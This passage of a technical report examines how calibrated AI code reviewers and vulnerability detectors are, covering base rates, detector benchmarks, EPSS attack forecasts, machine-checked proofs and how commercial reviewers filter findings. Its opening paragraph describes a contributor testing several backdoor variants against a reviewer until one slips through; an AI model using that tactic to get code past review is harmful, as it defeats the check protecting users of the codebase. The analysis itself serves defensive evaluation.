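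A bug that ordinary users almost never trigger by accident does little harm, but an attacker will look for the input that triggers it, and may also look for whatever the reviewer misses. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of deliberate backdoors, and a malicious contributor writes ten versions of one and runs them all through the same reviewer before submitting anything. If the reviewer's chance of catching each version is independent of the others, there is an 89% chance that at least one gets through, and the contributor will submit one that did. The reviewer's probabilities may be calibrated for honest contributions, but they don't apply to code that was chosen because it passed review.

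### Rare faults and many functions

Suppose a codebase has 10,000 functions, 50 of them vulnerable. A detector catches 80% of the vulnerable ones, which is 40, and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,950, which is 199. Only 40 of its 239 flags, about 17%, are real. Catching all 50 would raise that share to only 20%, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 29%.

The 9,761 unflagged functions contain the other 10 vulnerabilities, so about 0.1% of them are vulnerable. A reviewer that gave each of these functions a 99.9% chance of being safe would be calibrated. But the codebase would certainly still be unsafe after every real finding was fixed, because those 10 vulnerabilities would remain.

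The same thing happens when nobody knows how many vulnerabilities there are. If 1,000 functions are each safe with probability 0.999, and independent, the chance that all of them are safe is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

Vulnerabilities are probably not independent. A developer who forgets to check lengths in one function is likely to forget in others, which concentrates the vulnerabilities in fewer codebases and leaves more with none. In principle, the chance that all 1,000 functions are safe can be anywhere from 0 to 0.999, even though the expected number of vulnerable functions is always one.

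For a 99% chance that all 1,000 functions are safe, again assuming independence, each would need a probability of about 0.99999 of being safe. That number is nearly impossible to check. To show with 95% confidence that at most 1 in 100,000 unflagged functions is vulnerable, someone would have to examine about 300,000 of them, find no vulnerabilities, and be sure they hadn't missed any.

### Cleaner datasets, worse results

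Most datasets of vulnerable code come from security fixes. The version of a function before the fix counts as vulnerable and the version after it as safe. As with ordinary bugs, a fix that also tidies other code produces wrong labels. Some fixes also don't work. De Wachter and colleagues cite a finding that about 6% of publicly reported security patches needed a further patch. The label may also depend on code outside the function. For example, a function that copies text without checking its length is harmless if every caller checks first.

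Detectors trained on such data look much worse now than they used to. As De Wachter and colleagues recount, Kang and others showed in 2022 that duplicated examples and leaks between training and test data had inflated the results of models that sort a static analyser's warnings. In 2024, Risse and Böhme found that the best detectors couldn't tell a vulnerable function from its patched version. Other researchers found that precision fell sharply at realistic base rates.

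PrimeVul, a dataset that came out of this criticism, removes duplicates, separates training from test code by date, and pairs each vulnerable function with its fixed version. A detector that reacts only to risky-looking code does badly on these pairs because both versions contain it. *ObliVul* (Tan, Gao et al., 2026) compared several detectors on them. CodeBERT flagged every function, fixed or not, which gives an accuracy of 50%. LineVul, a detector from 2022, reached 65%, and the paper's own system, also called ObliVul, reached 74%.

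ObliVul starts from the alerts of a static analyser. For each alert, a language model suggests what would make the code safe, such as a length check before a copy, and the system discards suggestions that don't match the structure of the program. It then simulates adding the missing check, or removing an existing one, and recalculates the risk of the suspect path. A final model combines the alerts into one risk score for the function. ObliVul was tested on 422 pairs, each made up of a vulnerable function and its fixed version. It classified both versions correctly in 60% of pairs, flagged both as vulnerable in 28%, and flagged only the fixed version in the remaining 13%. The fixed version scored lower than the vulnerable one in 65% of pairs, the same in 18% and higher in 17%.

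Tan and colleagues also drew reliability diagrams before and after temperature scaling. The raw scores already matched the observed shares of vulnerable functions fairly well, and scaling made only small corrections. Scores that compare the vulnerable and fixed versions of a function did not automatically improve calibration. A reviewer couldn't use those scores on new code anyway, because no fixed version exists yet.

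That result is encouraging, but half of the test functions are vulnerable. If only 0.5% were, as in the example above, the base-rate formula would turn a calibrated 0.80 probability of vulnerability into 0.02. The true probability could be higher, because PrimeVul's safe functions are repaired versions of vulnerable ones and probably look riskier than ordinary code.

### Scores that only order the work

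De Wachter and colleagues tested a much smaller tool, Intern-Decision-4B, on easier comparisons. It is an openly available decision model, which answers a fixed question in one pass by scoring each permitted answer. Its AUC was 0.73 for separating vulnerable functions from unrelated harmless ones, but only 0.56 for separating them from their own patched versions. It scored the faulty cJSON function 0.307 and the corrected one 0.294.

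The last two columns of the next table show what the measured error rates would mean in a codebase where 0.5% of functions are vulnerable.

| Detector and test | Vulnerable functions caught | Safe functions flagged | Flags that are real, if half of functions are vulnerable | Flags that are real, if 0.5% are | Unflagged functions that are vulnerable, if 0.5% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 80% | 2% | 98% | 17% | 0.10% |
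| LineVul, PrimeVul pairs | 46% | 15% | 75% | 1.5% | 0.32% |
| ObliVul, PrimeVul pairs | 87% | 40% | 68% | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| ObliVul, Linux kernel pairs | 91% | 11% | 89% | 3.9% | 0.05% |
| Intern-Decision-4B, unrelated code | 15% | 6% | 71% | 1.2% | 0.45% |

The tests of LineVul and ObliVul measured false alarms on repaired code, so their rates on ordinary code may be lower. The Linux result comes from only 97 pairs, after further training on kernel code. Even so, none of the measured detectors has a false-alarm rate close to the 2% generously assumed in the example. When Intern-Decision-4B does not flag a function, the chance of a vulnerability falls only from 0.50% to 0.45%.

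The scores of such models also depend heavily on details unrelated to the code. De Wachter and colleagues found that, at a threshold of 0.5, one small model flagged 84% of harmless functions and another flagged none. Switching the serving software for Intern-Decision-4B reduced the share of vulnerable functions it caught from 20% to 15%, though its AUC stayed the same. In one evaluation, a model's average stated probability was 0.35, which was 70 times the true rate of 0.005.

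Larger general models have not done well either. Siddiq and colleagues had their three models fix known vulnerabilities in real codebases, then ran each project's tests and a working attack against the patches. As before, a patch that broke the program counted as a failure. The average ECE was between 0.70 and 0.73. Depending on the model, 70 to 83% of all patches failed despite a stated probability of at least 80% that they were secure. None of the three is a leading model today.

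De Wachter and colleagues therefore use the scores almost entirely to decide what to read first. Rule-based programs search for suspicious functions, such as one missing a check that an earlier security fix added to a similar function. Intern-Decision-4B ranks the candidates, and people and stronger coding agents investigate from the top.

The model's ordering helps somewhat. In a test on 75 known vulnerabilities, the faulty function was among the top 25 candidates for its project in 16 cases, compared with 11 expected from a random order. Most of the misses happened before the ranking, because the fixed rules had selected the faulty function in only 29 of the 75 cases. On the lists from the researchers' own search, the model put 7.5 times as many confirmed findings in the top ten as a random order would have. That figure overstates the benefit of the ordering, because reviewers read the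 same lists from the top and had less opportunity to confirm findings further down.

They also estimated that if one candidate in 200 were real, about 9% of the top 25, or roughly two, would be real. That is 18 times the base rate, which makes reading the top 25 a sensible use of a reader's time, but a calibrated probability for even these candidates would average about 0.09.

### The probability of an attack

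The security industry has one probability that its makers check against outcomes, but it describes attackers' behavior rather than the code. It comes from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). For each vulnerability in the public CVE catalogue, EPSS estimates the probability that sensors will observe an attempt to exploit it within the next 30 days.

*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version of the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). It counts an attempted attack whether or not the attack succeeds, and whether or not the target has the vulnerability. Its data on attacks come from sensor networks around the world, run by several organisations. The model is a large collection of decision trees with 1,477 inputs, including the software's maker, the type of fault, the age of the vulnerability's entry and whether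 anyone has published attack code. The first version predicted attacks within a year, but security teams found that impractical because they plan their repairs about a month ahead.

The test compared the model's probabilities from 1 December 2022 with the attacks of the following 30 days. The model was trained on data up to the end of October. Its Brier score was 0.0162, which Jacobs and colleagues call "objectively very low". But attacks are rare, so even a constant forecast would score low. Sensors saw attempts against almost 8,000 of the 192,035 vulnerabilities, or about 4.2%, and always stating 4.2% would have scored 0.040. The model's skill is therefore about 0.59. That is far better than nearly all the scores for code correctness in the earlier sections, and the calibration plot runs close to the diagonal.

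Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* announced the latest version, which covers more than 318,000 vulnerabilities, for release on 15 June 2026. On data from 4 May, it scored 0.633 for ranking, compared with 0.514 for the previous version and about 0.025 for random guessing. The company says it also refined the calibration, but the announcement gives no Brier score, and the old score can't be used instead. If random guessing scores 0.025 because attackers target about 2.5% of vulnerabilities, always predicting that rate would give a Brier score of 0.024. A score of 0.0162 would then mean a skill of only 0.34.

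The base rate seems to change over time. Jacobs (2025), in *Introducing EPSS Version 4*, put the number of vulnerabilities under attack at around 12,000 a month, about 50% more than in December 2022.

EPSS is useful partly because the older and better-known rating, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), doesn't measure how likely an attack is. It rates severity from 0 to 10, based on how much damage an attack could do and how easy it would be. The SANS Internet Storm Center points out that a 9.8 in obscure software that nobody attacks is less dangerous than a 6.5 that criminals are using for ransomware. In the December 2022 test, fixing everything with a severity of 7 or more would have covered 82% of the vulnerabilities under attack, but it would have meant fixing 58% of all published vulnerabilities. EPSS covered the same share with 7%. Of the vulnerabilities rated 9.1 or higher,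 6.1% came under attack, not much more than the 4.2% for vulnerabilities in general.

GitHub (2024) shows EPSS scores to developers in two forms. In its example, a score of 90.534% at the 95th percentile means a 90.534% chance of an attack in the next 30 days, and that 95% of other vulnerabilities are less likely to see one. (Meta's risk score for code changes has only the second kind of number.)

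An AI code reviewer can't apply these probabilities to its findings, because EPSS covers only confirmed, published vulnerabilities. To calculate the risk from an unconfirmed finding, a team has to multiply the probability that the fault is real by the probability of an attack if it is. That second probability may be quite different from an EPSS score if attackers don't yet know about the fault.

Every vulnerability that EPSS scores has an outcome within 30 days, including those it scores low. No code reviewer has this advantage, because a vulnerability in an unflagged function can stay hidden for years. However, EPSS is calibrated for observed attacks, and some attacks go unobserved. The sensors mostly detect attacks for which someone has written a signature, and they detect attacks over public networks better than attacks on industrial or medical equipment.

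### A reproduced failure

Once someone has made a program fail, there is little need for a probability that the fault exists. De Wachter and colleagues searched more than 4,000 projects and ended with 187 confirmed findings. Each finding had to cause a crash under AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it uses memory it shouldn't, and then crash a second build with extra protections. It also had to pass a review, and the model's score did not affect the verdict.

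The crash does not prove that the real software is vulnerable, because it happens in a small program written to trigger the fault, and the real software may never pass such an input to the function. De Wachter and colleagues rated the severity of 160 of the 187 findings as high or critical, but they based those ratings on the worst an attacker might achieve, which can be much worse than the crash they saw.

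A working attack is stronger evidence of a vulnerability than an estimated probability. One cited OpenAI run found 948 faults in the Linux kernel that let an ordinary user take full control of the machine, and it proved each one with an attack that did so. The run cost about $1.2 million, or $1,280 per fault, including the search. For a component that millions of machines depend on, producing working attacks may be a better use of money than refining the probabilities on a list of suspected faults.

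Reproduction can't show that code is safe, however, and for that a team needs a different kind of evidence.

### A machine-checked proof

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs of security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, describes it as the gold standard for correctness but too expensive for almost everyone. Anthropic says that verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Claude wrote the proofs for the 123 libraries in a collaboration with a company called Theorem.

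The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Each library already had small test programs for fuzzing. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the team automatically turned these tests into formal statements, which Claude then had to prove. The proof covers every input up to 64 MB, including those a fuzzer would not try. The proofs total about 180 million lines written for Rocq, a program that checks proofs. A compiled program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines.

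Attempting the proofs also revealed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory fault in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. In some cases Claude had to repair the code before it could prove anything about it.

We can accept the proofs without trusting Claude. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model hallucinates a proof, because the checker will reject it. The checker is a small program that applies the same rules to every proof, however confident the model's output sounds.

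A proof also keeps small risks from adding up across functions. The remaining uncertainty, such as whether the mathematical model of the processor is accurate, applies to the program as a whole. If, for illustration, the chance of a mistake there were 1%, the chance that the proven property holds would be at least 99%, however many functions the program had. Without a proof, if each of a thousand functions independently had a 99.9% chance of satisfying the property, the chance that all of them did would be about 37%.

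But the property is narrower than "this library is safe". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the conditions. The proofs cover 239 entry points and inputs under 64 MB, so they exclude larger inputs and any code that these tests never reach. The test programs run a single thread, so the proofs also exclude faults that appear only when several parts of a program run at once. Finally, the proofs assume a modelled version of Linux on RISC-V, a type of processor much less common than the x86 chips in most PCs and servers. They don't apply to a library compiled for x86, because it consists of different instructions.

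That last gap may be closing. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a machine-checked proof that covers a complete Linux process running an x86 program built with glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. It is thought to be the first such proof published. Because the proof is about the compiled program, a bug in the compiler can't undermine it.

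The choice of property is harder to fix. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss a case in which an Anthropic engineer had Claude translate one of the company's code libraries into formal mathematics, which led to 16 pull requests that fixed real bugs. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs but think it doesn't settle whether the code is correct, because a proof covers only its own model of the code and its own specification. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but still doesn't feel much confidence on hearing that a system has been formally verified.

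Claude's proofs for the 123 libraries show that the tested code exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. A payment system that charges a customer twice can also exit normally, so a no-crash proof would succeed despite the fault. A proof would reveal the fault only if someone had specified that each order may lead to only one charge.

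## How deployed AI reviewers decide which findings to post

Few code changes come with a machine-checked proof. For the rest, developers rely on what an AI reviewer reports. Current products discard some candidate findings before anyone sees them, based on how likely each one seems to be real or how much it seems to matter. Developers seldom see that likelihood as a number.

### From the change to the comment

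The earlier change retries a payment without a check. A reviewer that sees only the changed lines can't know whether the function they call already makes that check, so the first step is to gather context.

*OpenCodeReview* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes Alibaba's open-source code reviewer. The reviewer uses fixed rules to choose which files to review and to give each one a checklist suited to its type. One agent per file then reads the changed lines and explores the codebase with a few tools, which return at most 500 lines per read and 100 matches per search. By default, the agent stops after 30 rounds. These limits save money and make repeated reviews of the same change more consistent.

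Some requirements are known only to a project's developers. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) gives the example of renaming a notification that one program sends to others. The code still compiles, but programs listening for the old name stop receiving it. OpenAI's Codex reviewer can read such requirements as rules from a file in the repository. OpenAI built a test suite from known violations and harmless lookalikes, on which the reviewer reported 98% of the required findings with the rules and 58.3% without them. Broadly worded rules easily created noise.

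The reviewers then search for bugs. Anthropic gives each agent a different class of problem, while Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had its reviewer Bugbot look for all kinds of bugs several times. According to Cursor's description, quoted in the forum post *Bug bot efficiency*, the launch version made eight passes over the change, each in a different random order, and dropped any bug that only one pass found.

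This is the agreement signal described earlier, and it filters out random errors well, but not repeated ones. If the passes are independent, a bug that each pass has a 50% chance of finding passes the vote 96% of the time, while a misreading that each pass has a 5% chance of making gets through only 6% of the time. The number of passes that found a bug could also be used to estimate a probability, but none of the later steps in Cursor's description uses it, so after the vote a bug found twice counts as much as one found eight times.

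A further step checks the surviving candidates. Bugbot used a separate validator model. OpenCodeReview calls the same model again but shows it only the changed lines and the comments, on the theory that a model shown its earlier research tends to confirm its earlier conclusions. The second call removes a comment only if the changed lines contradict it. In the payment example, it removes the false finding if the change itself contains the supposedly missing check, but not if the check is in another file, because the model isn't shown that file. Passing this step therefore shows only that the changed lines don't contradict the comment, not that the comment is probably right.

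Anthropic also offers a free plugin in which five agents review the change, one using the code's history and another the comments on earlier pull requests. According to Anthropic, the plugin scores each finding for confidence from 0 to 100 and by default posts only those that score 80 or higher.

The reviewer then merges duplicates, which can change what a probability would refer to. Since May 2026, Copilot has grouped similar comments, so a poor variable name used in ten places produces one comment (GitHub, 2026). If only nine of the ten places need the change, it is unclear whether the comment is right. GitHub also warns that Copilot may repeat comments on a second review, even if developers resolved or downvoted them. Anyone who treats these repeats as new findings will count some mistakes more than once.

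Finally, the reviewer ranks the findings and posts them. Anthropic's hosted product ranks by severity, so a minor bug that is almost certainly real appears below a serious one that may not be.

### What reaches the developer

OpenAI's hosted reviewer posts only problems of the two highest priorities, P0 and P1, according to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*. OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* (2025) explains how teams can run the reviewer on their own servers. In that setup, the model must return a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each finding, plus a verdict on whether the whole patch is correct, with its own confidence score. A script prints all of these in the comments.

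The script posts every finding, however low its score. Anthropic's plugin instead uses the score to filter findings, and its description doesn't mention showing the score to the developer. OpenAI's instructions to the model never define a finding's score. It could mean the chance that the fault exists, that it matters, or that the line number is right.

The score for the whole patch is easier to interpret. A verdict of "patch is incorrect" with a confidence of 0.9 should mean a 10% chance that the patch is correct. However, the instructions recommend GPT-5.2-Codex, which was badly overconfident about its own patches in the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues. That experiment used different tasks and wording, but a team would be unwise to rely on the score without checking it against outcomes.

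Greptile, another AI reviewer, publishes a confidence score that rates how ready a change is to merge from 0 to 5, not the probability that it is correct or safe. According to Greptile's *Anatomy of a Review*, the score depends on the number and severity of the issues, the complexity of the change and how well it fits the codebase. Greptile adds that a 3 on a payments feature is more serious than a 3 on an internal script. CodeRabbit added severity tags in 2025, after a switch to GPT-5 led users to complain of pedantic reviews, according to its *GPT-5 Codex* (2025).

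| Product | Confidence number described | What the developer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's hosted Code Review | None | Important, Nit or Pre-existing |
| Anthropic's plugin | 0 to 100 for each finding | Findings that score at least 80 |
| OpenAI's hosted Codex review | None | P0 and P1 findings |
| OpenAI's self-hosted version | 0 to 1 for each finding and for the patch | Both numbers, in the comments |
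| GitHub Copilot | None | High, Medium or Low severity, and whether the change is ready to approve |
| Greptile | None for findings | P0, P1 or P2, and 0 to 5 for the change |
| CodeRabbit (2025) | None | Severity tag |

Going by this documentation, none of the hosted products publishes a probability that a finding is real. The nearest thing in Anthropic's current tools is the choice of effort level in its local review command. Anthropic says that lower levels report only the highest-confidence findings, while higher levels may include less certain ones. The developer can therefore set a rough confidence cutoff, but isn't told how any finding compares with it.

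Copilot comes closest to judging the whole change. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that every review now includes an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve. Administrators can also let Copilot approve changes itself, though this is off by default.

### The posting threshold

Suppose a real finding brings a benefit B, a false one has a cost C, and the reviewer gives a finding probability p of being real. The expected value of posting it is

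pB − (1 − p)C.

This is positive when

p > C / (B + C).

If catching the payment bug saves 120 minutes and a false alarm wastes 15, the reviewer should post any finding whose probability of being correct is above 15 / 135 ≈ 0.11. Findings just above that threshold will be wrong almost nine times out of ten. But false alarms also make developers less willing to read the next comment. If including that effect raises the time lost per false alarm to 60 minutes, the threshold becomes 60 / 180 ≈ 0.33.

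In OpenAI's *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) give a slightly fuller version. They also subtract V, the time the developer spends checking a finding whether or not it is real, so the threshold becomes (C + V) / (B + C). If B is 120 minutes, checking takes 15 minutes, and a false alarm does damage equivalent to another 45 minutes, the threshold is (45 + 15) / (120 + 45) ≈ 0.36.

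B also depends on the bug. In the simple version, if a false alarm wastes 60 minutes, a bug that would waste 20 hours is worth reporting at a probability of 5%, while one that would waste five minutes needs 92%. Trębacz and colleagues note that a correct comment about style can even do more harm than good, for example by pointing out a typo in someone's private research notebook. No probability is high enough to justify posting such a comment. Filtering only by severity ignores p, and filtering only by confidence ignores B.

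We can also use a product's threshold to work out how harmful a false alarm would have to be to justify it. If the plugin's score of 80 were a calibrated probability of 0.8, the cutoff would make sense if a false alarm did four times as much harm as catching a real bug does good. For the payment bug, a false alarm would have to be as bad as losing eight hours of work. Perhaps Anthropic values developers' trust that highly, but it seems more likely that it chose 80 because that score worked well in practice.

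The rule works only if p is calibrated, at least near the threshold. In the earlier example of 100 findings, the reviewer gave 50 findings a probability of 0.9, and 80% of them were real. It gave the other 50 a probability of 0.3, and 20% of them were real. At a threshold of 0.33 it posts only the first group, and at 0.11 it posts both. Correct probabilities would lead to the same decisions at both thresholds, so the overconfidence does no harm. But if a false alarm wastes 40 minutes, the threshold is 0.25. The reviewer then posts the second group because 0.3 is above the threshold, even though only 20% of those findings are real. Posting them loses an average of eight minutes per finding, or nearly seven hours in total.

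A team can avoid this without calibrating every score. It can check which findings are real at various scores, find the score at which about a quarter are, and post everything above that. This assumes that findings with higher scores are more likely to be real, and the team has to repeat the work whenever it changes how it weighs false alarms against missed problems.

Calibrated probabilities also predict precision, because the expected share of real findings among those posted is their average probability. If a reviewer posts 10 findings at 0.9, 20 at 0.6 and 30 at 0.4, about 33 of the 60 should be real, a precision of 55%. The average is always at least as high as the threshold and usually well above it. (Google's 10% ceiling on false alarms from its static analysers is a limit on the average, so it doesn't require every finding to be 90% certain.)

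The same reasoning applies to approving a change, where the worse mistake is to accept bad code. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) summarises an experiment in which a language model estimated the chance that a patch would fail, without information about how serious each kind of mistake was, and ordinary code applied the threshold. When accepting a bad patch was treated as ten times worse than rejecting a good one, every version of the system rejected every patch.

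That was probably the right decision. The separate model that monitored the patches caught 54.5% of failures and passed 65% of good patches. If half of all patches fail, a patch that passes this monitor still has a 41% chance of failing. At those costs, accepting it would be justified only if that chance were below 9%.

### OpenAI's Codex reviewer

OpenAI chose to miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues argue that developers will bypass a slow or noisy reviewer, which then catches nothing. In the posting rule, this means they think C is large. They can move the cutoff by instructing the reviewer to report only the most critical and certain problems or as many findings as possible. The rule includes a probability, but they don't report measuring it for individual findings.

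When OpenAI uses a reviewer to grade a model's code during training, it tries to catch more bugs than in deployment and accepts more false alarms, because the false alarms don't waste a developer's time. A well-calibrated reviewer could in principle do both grading and deployed review, with a different threshold for each. OpenAI trains separate reviewers, partly because the deployed one has to guess what a developer intended, while the grader can have extra information about the task.

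Human graders examined AI review comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. When GPT-5 saw only the changed lines, it found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. With access to the whole repository and the ability to run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Training specifically for review improved the results further.

Within OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The share was 53% for comments on changes by humans and 46% for comments on changes written entirely by Codex. People may take less trouble over code they didn't write, or the reviewer's comments may be right less often on Codex's changes. In the second case, a single probability that a comment is right would be somewhat off for at least one kind of change.

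Trębacz and colleagues also report that letting the reviewer think for longer mostly improved its calibration and reduced false alarms, though they give no calibration figures. Their test used issues that people had already confirmed, so, as they point out, it can't be used to check whether any new issues the reviewer finds with more time are correct.

### "Marked incorrect" is not a false positive rate

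In March 2026, Anthropic reported that its own engineers marked less than 1% of its AI reviewer's findings as incorrect. It also reported that the reviewer finds issues in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and in 31% of changes of under 50 lines, with an average of 0.5.

It would be a mistake to conclude that over 99% of the findings were real. An engineer has to notice that a finding is false and then bother to say so. Ignoring those who mark true findings by mistake,

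share marked incorrect = share that are false × chance that someone marks a false one.

The share of false findings that Anthropic's engineers mark isn't public. In the open-source projects that Cynthia and colleagues studied, about 7% of unresolved comments drew any reply. If engineers mark false findings at a similar rate, say 6%, then 150 false findings out of 1,000 would produce nine marks, or 0.9% of all findings. "Less than 1%" would therefore be compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 15%. If engineers marked half of the false findings, the false positive rate would be below 2%.

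A convincing false finding could also lead a developer to "fix" correct code and introduce a bug, as iabervon (2026) points out in *False positive identification rate*, a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN. iabervon notes that people usually treat false alarms as wasteful but safe because they assume the developer will do nothing. If the developer does change the code, the finding would count as a success in any statistic based on code changes, and the true value of C would include the harm from the new bug.

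Since August 2026, developers who resolve a Copilot comment have been able to label it "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect" (GitHub, 2026). These labels are more informative than a thumbs-down because they separate true findings that aren't worth fixing from false ones. Labeling is optional, so GitHub still learns little about the comments that developers ignore.

*Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* (Zhao) reports that when Cursor's Bugbot left beta in July 2025, developers were resolving 52% of its findings by the time they merged the change. That rate has since risen to nearly 80%. Zhao counts the unresolved findings as false positives, but some were surely real bugs that developers decided to leave.

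A language model also classifies each finding as resolved or not by comparing it with the final code. Cursor used the same method to rank Bugbot above several competitors. Because Cursor chose the method and sells Bugbot, the ranking is at most a reason to run an independent comparison.

### Linux kernel patches

Linux kernel developers debate AI reviewers in public, which gives a view from outside the companies that sell them. Gushchin (2026), in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, presented a free reviewer that reads patches sent to the kernel's main mailing lists. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sashiko found 53% of a set of 1,000 recent bugs, all 1,000 of which human reviewers had missed. This figure still comes from the tool's maker, since Gushchin works at Google, which pays for the computing.

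Every change in that set was known to contain a bug, so the figure measures recall. Recall had been in the low 30s a couple of months earlier, before Sashiko had better models and instructions. The figure doesn't measure how often Sashiko flags correct patches. Gushchin says such false positives are much harder to measure and asks for a vetted set of bug-free changes to test on. After reading reviews by hand, Gushchin reports that Sashiko's findings are rarely "dead wrong" but can be nitpicks.

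The kernel developers disagreed about how useful the reviews were. According to *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), Andrew Morton wanted to make Sashiko mandatory in reviews of changes to the kernel's memory management, and cited a hit rate of about 60% on actual bugs. Lorenzo Stoakes objected that this was the share of reviews that identified a real bug, so the share of correct comments must be lower.

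How much lower depends on the number of comments per review. If each review had three comments, and each comment were independently right with probability p, then

1 − (1 − p)³ = 0.6, which gives p ≈ 0.26.

With five comments per review, p would be about 0.17. Comments on the same patch are probably not independent, so with three comments per review, the true share of correct comments could be from 20% (if each successful review has exactly one) to 60% (if it has three).

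At a rate of 26% real findings, both developers could have been right about the tool's value. If a real finding saves 120 minutes, as assumed earlier, the average comment would save about 20 minutes if a false alarm wasted 15 minutes and lose about 13 if it wasted 60. A maintainer with a long queue of patches might well put the time lost to a false alarm closer to 60 minutes.

Sashiko's wording may already carry some information about confidence. Replying to iabervon, another LWN reader reported never having seen the tool be wrong when it firmly called something a bug, and said its more hesitant remarks were of lower quality. This is one user's impression, but it would be easy to test by sorting past comments by how firmly they are worded and counting how many of each kind were right.

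Li and colleagues cite a larger study, of 3,109 pull requests, in which 45.2% of those reviewed only by AI were merged, compared with 68.4% of those reviewed only by humans. In 60% of the rejected AI-only cases, less than 30% of the feedback was useful by the study's measure. The difference in merge rates may be a poor measure of review quality, because a change that no human bothers to review is probably less likely to be merged anyway.

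### Benchmarks

AACR-Bench, a public benchmark for code review, contains 200 real pull requests from 50 open-source projects in ten languages. Its reference answers are 1,505 comments that more than 80 senior engineers checked in three rounds. A language model checks whether each comment from the AI reviewer being tested raises the same concern as a reference comment at the same place in the code. Precision is the share of the reviewer's comments that match a reference comment, recall is the share of reference comments that the reviewer matches, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

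Li and colleagues tested OpenCodeReview on it with six models. The last two columns below show the result of applying the posting rule to their counts, assuming that each match saves 120 minutes and each comment without a match wastes either 15 or 60 minutes.

| Model | Comments posted | Precision | Recall | F1 | Hours saved, false alarm at 15 minutes | Hours saved, false alarm at 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
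| Claude Opus 4.6 | 889 | 34% | 20% | 25% | 455 | 14 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 1,096 | 25% | 18% | 21% | 347 | −268 |
| GPT-5.5 | 728 | 32% | 16% | 21% | 345 | −26 |
| GLM-5.1 | 820 | 29% | 16% | 20% | 328 | −109 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 465 | 38% | 12% | 18% | 280 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 624 | 31% | 13% | 18% | 274 | −51 |

Opus 4.6 has the best F1 and saves the most time when false alarms take little time to dismiss. Opus 4.8 posts about half as many comments and is the better choice when false alarms take a lot of time, although its F1 is among the lowest. F1 uses a fixed trade-off between missed bugs and false alarms, so a team still needs its own estimates of B and C.

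The true precision is probably higher than the table shows. The benchmark counts a comment about a real bug as wrong if the bug is missing from the reference comments, or if the comment is attached to the wrong place. The judging model can also wrongly accept or reject a comment. A reviewer calibrated to this benchmark would give the probability that its comment matches a reference comment, which might be lower than the probability that the comment identifies a real bug.

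Li and colleagues found that OpenCodeReview had a higher F1 than Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with every model on which they compared the tools. Here again, the tool's maker ran the comparison, so someone else needs to repeat it, especially since the paper gives two different totals, 4,580 and 5,980, for the comments Claude Code posted in one configuration.

AACR-Bench's scores depend only on the comments a reviewer posts, so a reviewer that gives a correct comment a probability of 0.95 gets the same credit as one that gives it 0.35. Testing calibration on the same pull requests would require the reviewer to give a probability for every comment it posts and, ideally, for the candidates it decided not to post.

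## How developers respond to false alarms

The posting rule in the last section included a guess at how much a false alarm discourages developers from reading the next comment. Since 2006, companies that ran static analysers on their own code have seen how large that effect can be, mostly from developers ignoring the results.

### Alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond less to warnings after many false ones. The term comes from hospitals, where monitors sound all day for patients who are fine, and aviation has a similar problem with cockpit warnings. Neither setting is much like code review, because a review comment comes with an explanation and can wait, unlike a monitor alarm, which may need a response within seconds.

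The basic mechanism should carry over, though. Suppose checking a comment takes 15 minutes and catching a real bug saves 120. Reading comments is then worthwhile as long as the developer believes that more than one in eight is real. Developers don't know the reviewer's true precision, so they estimate it from experience. Suppose a developer starts with an estimate of one in two, as if they had already seen one real comment and one false one. After three false comments in a row, the estimate falls to one in five. After seven, it is one in nine, which is below the one-in-eight threshold, so the developer stops reading.

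Once developers decide that an AI reviewer's comments aren't worth reading, they miss the real findings along with the false ones. They also never learn that the comments have improved, so the supplier could halve its false alarms the next month without winning them back.

A reviewer that reports more can therefore end up catching less. If it posts 100 comments, 40 of them real, and developers read half, they see 20 real bugs. If it posts only its best 40, of which 30 are real, and developers read nine in ten, they see 27. (These numbers are invented, and they assume that people skip comments at random.)

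It is reasonable for developers to skip a reviewer's comments when most have been false. A calibrated probability on each comment would help these developers, because they could judge comments individually instead of by the reviewer's average record. But a developer who is worn out may skip even a comment marked 95% likely to be correct.

The evidence from software consists mostly of companies' accounts, surveys, and records of clicks and fixes. None of the studies below varied only the share of false alarms and counted the real bugs that developers missed. The studies show that developers ignore many warnings, but it is harder to tell how often they do so because of earlier false alarms.

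### FindBugs at Google

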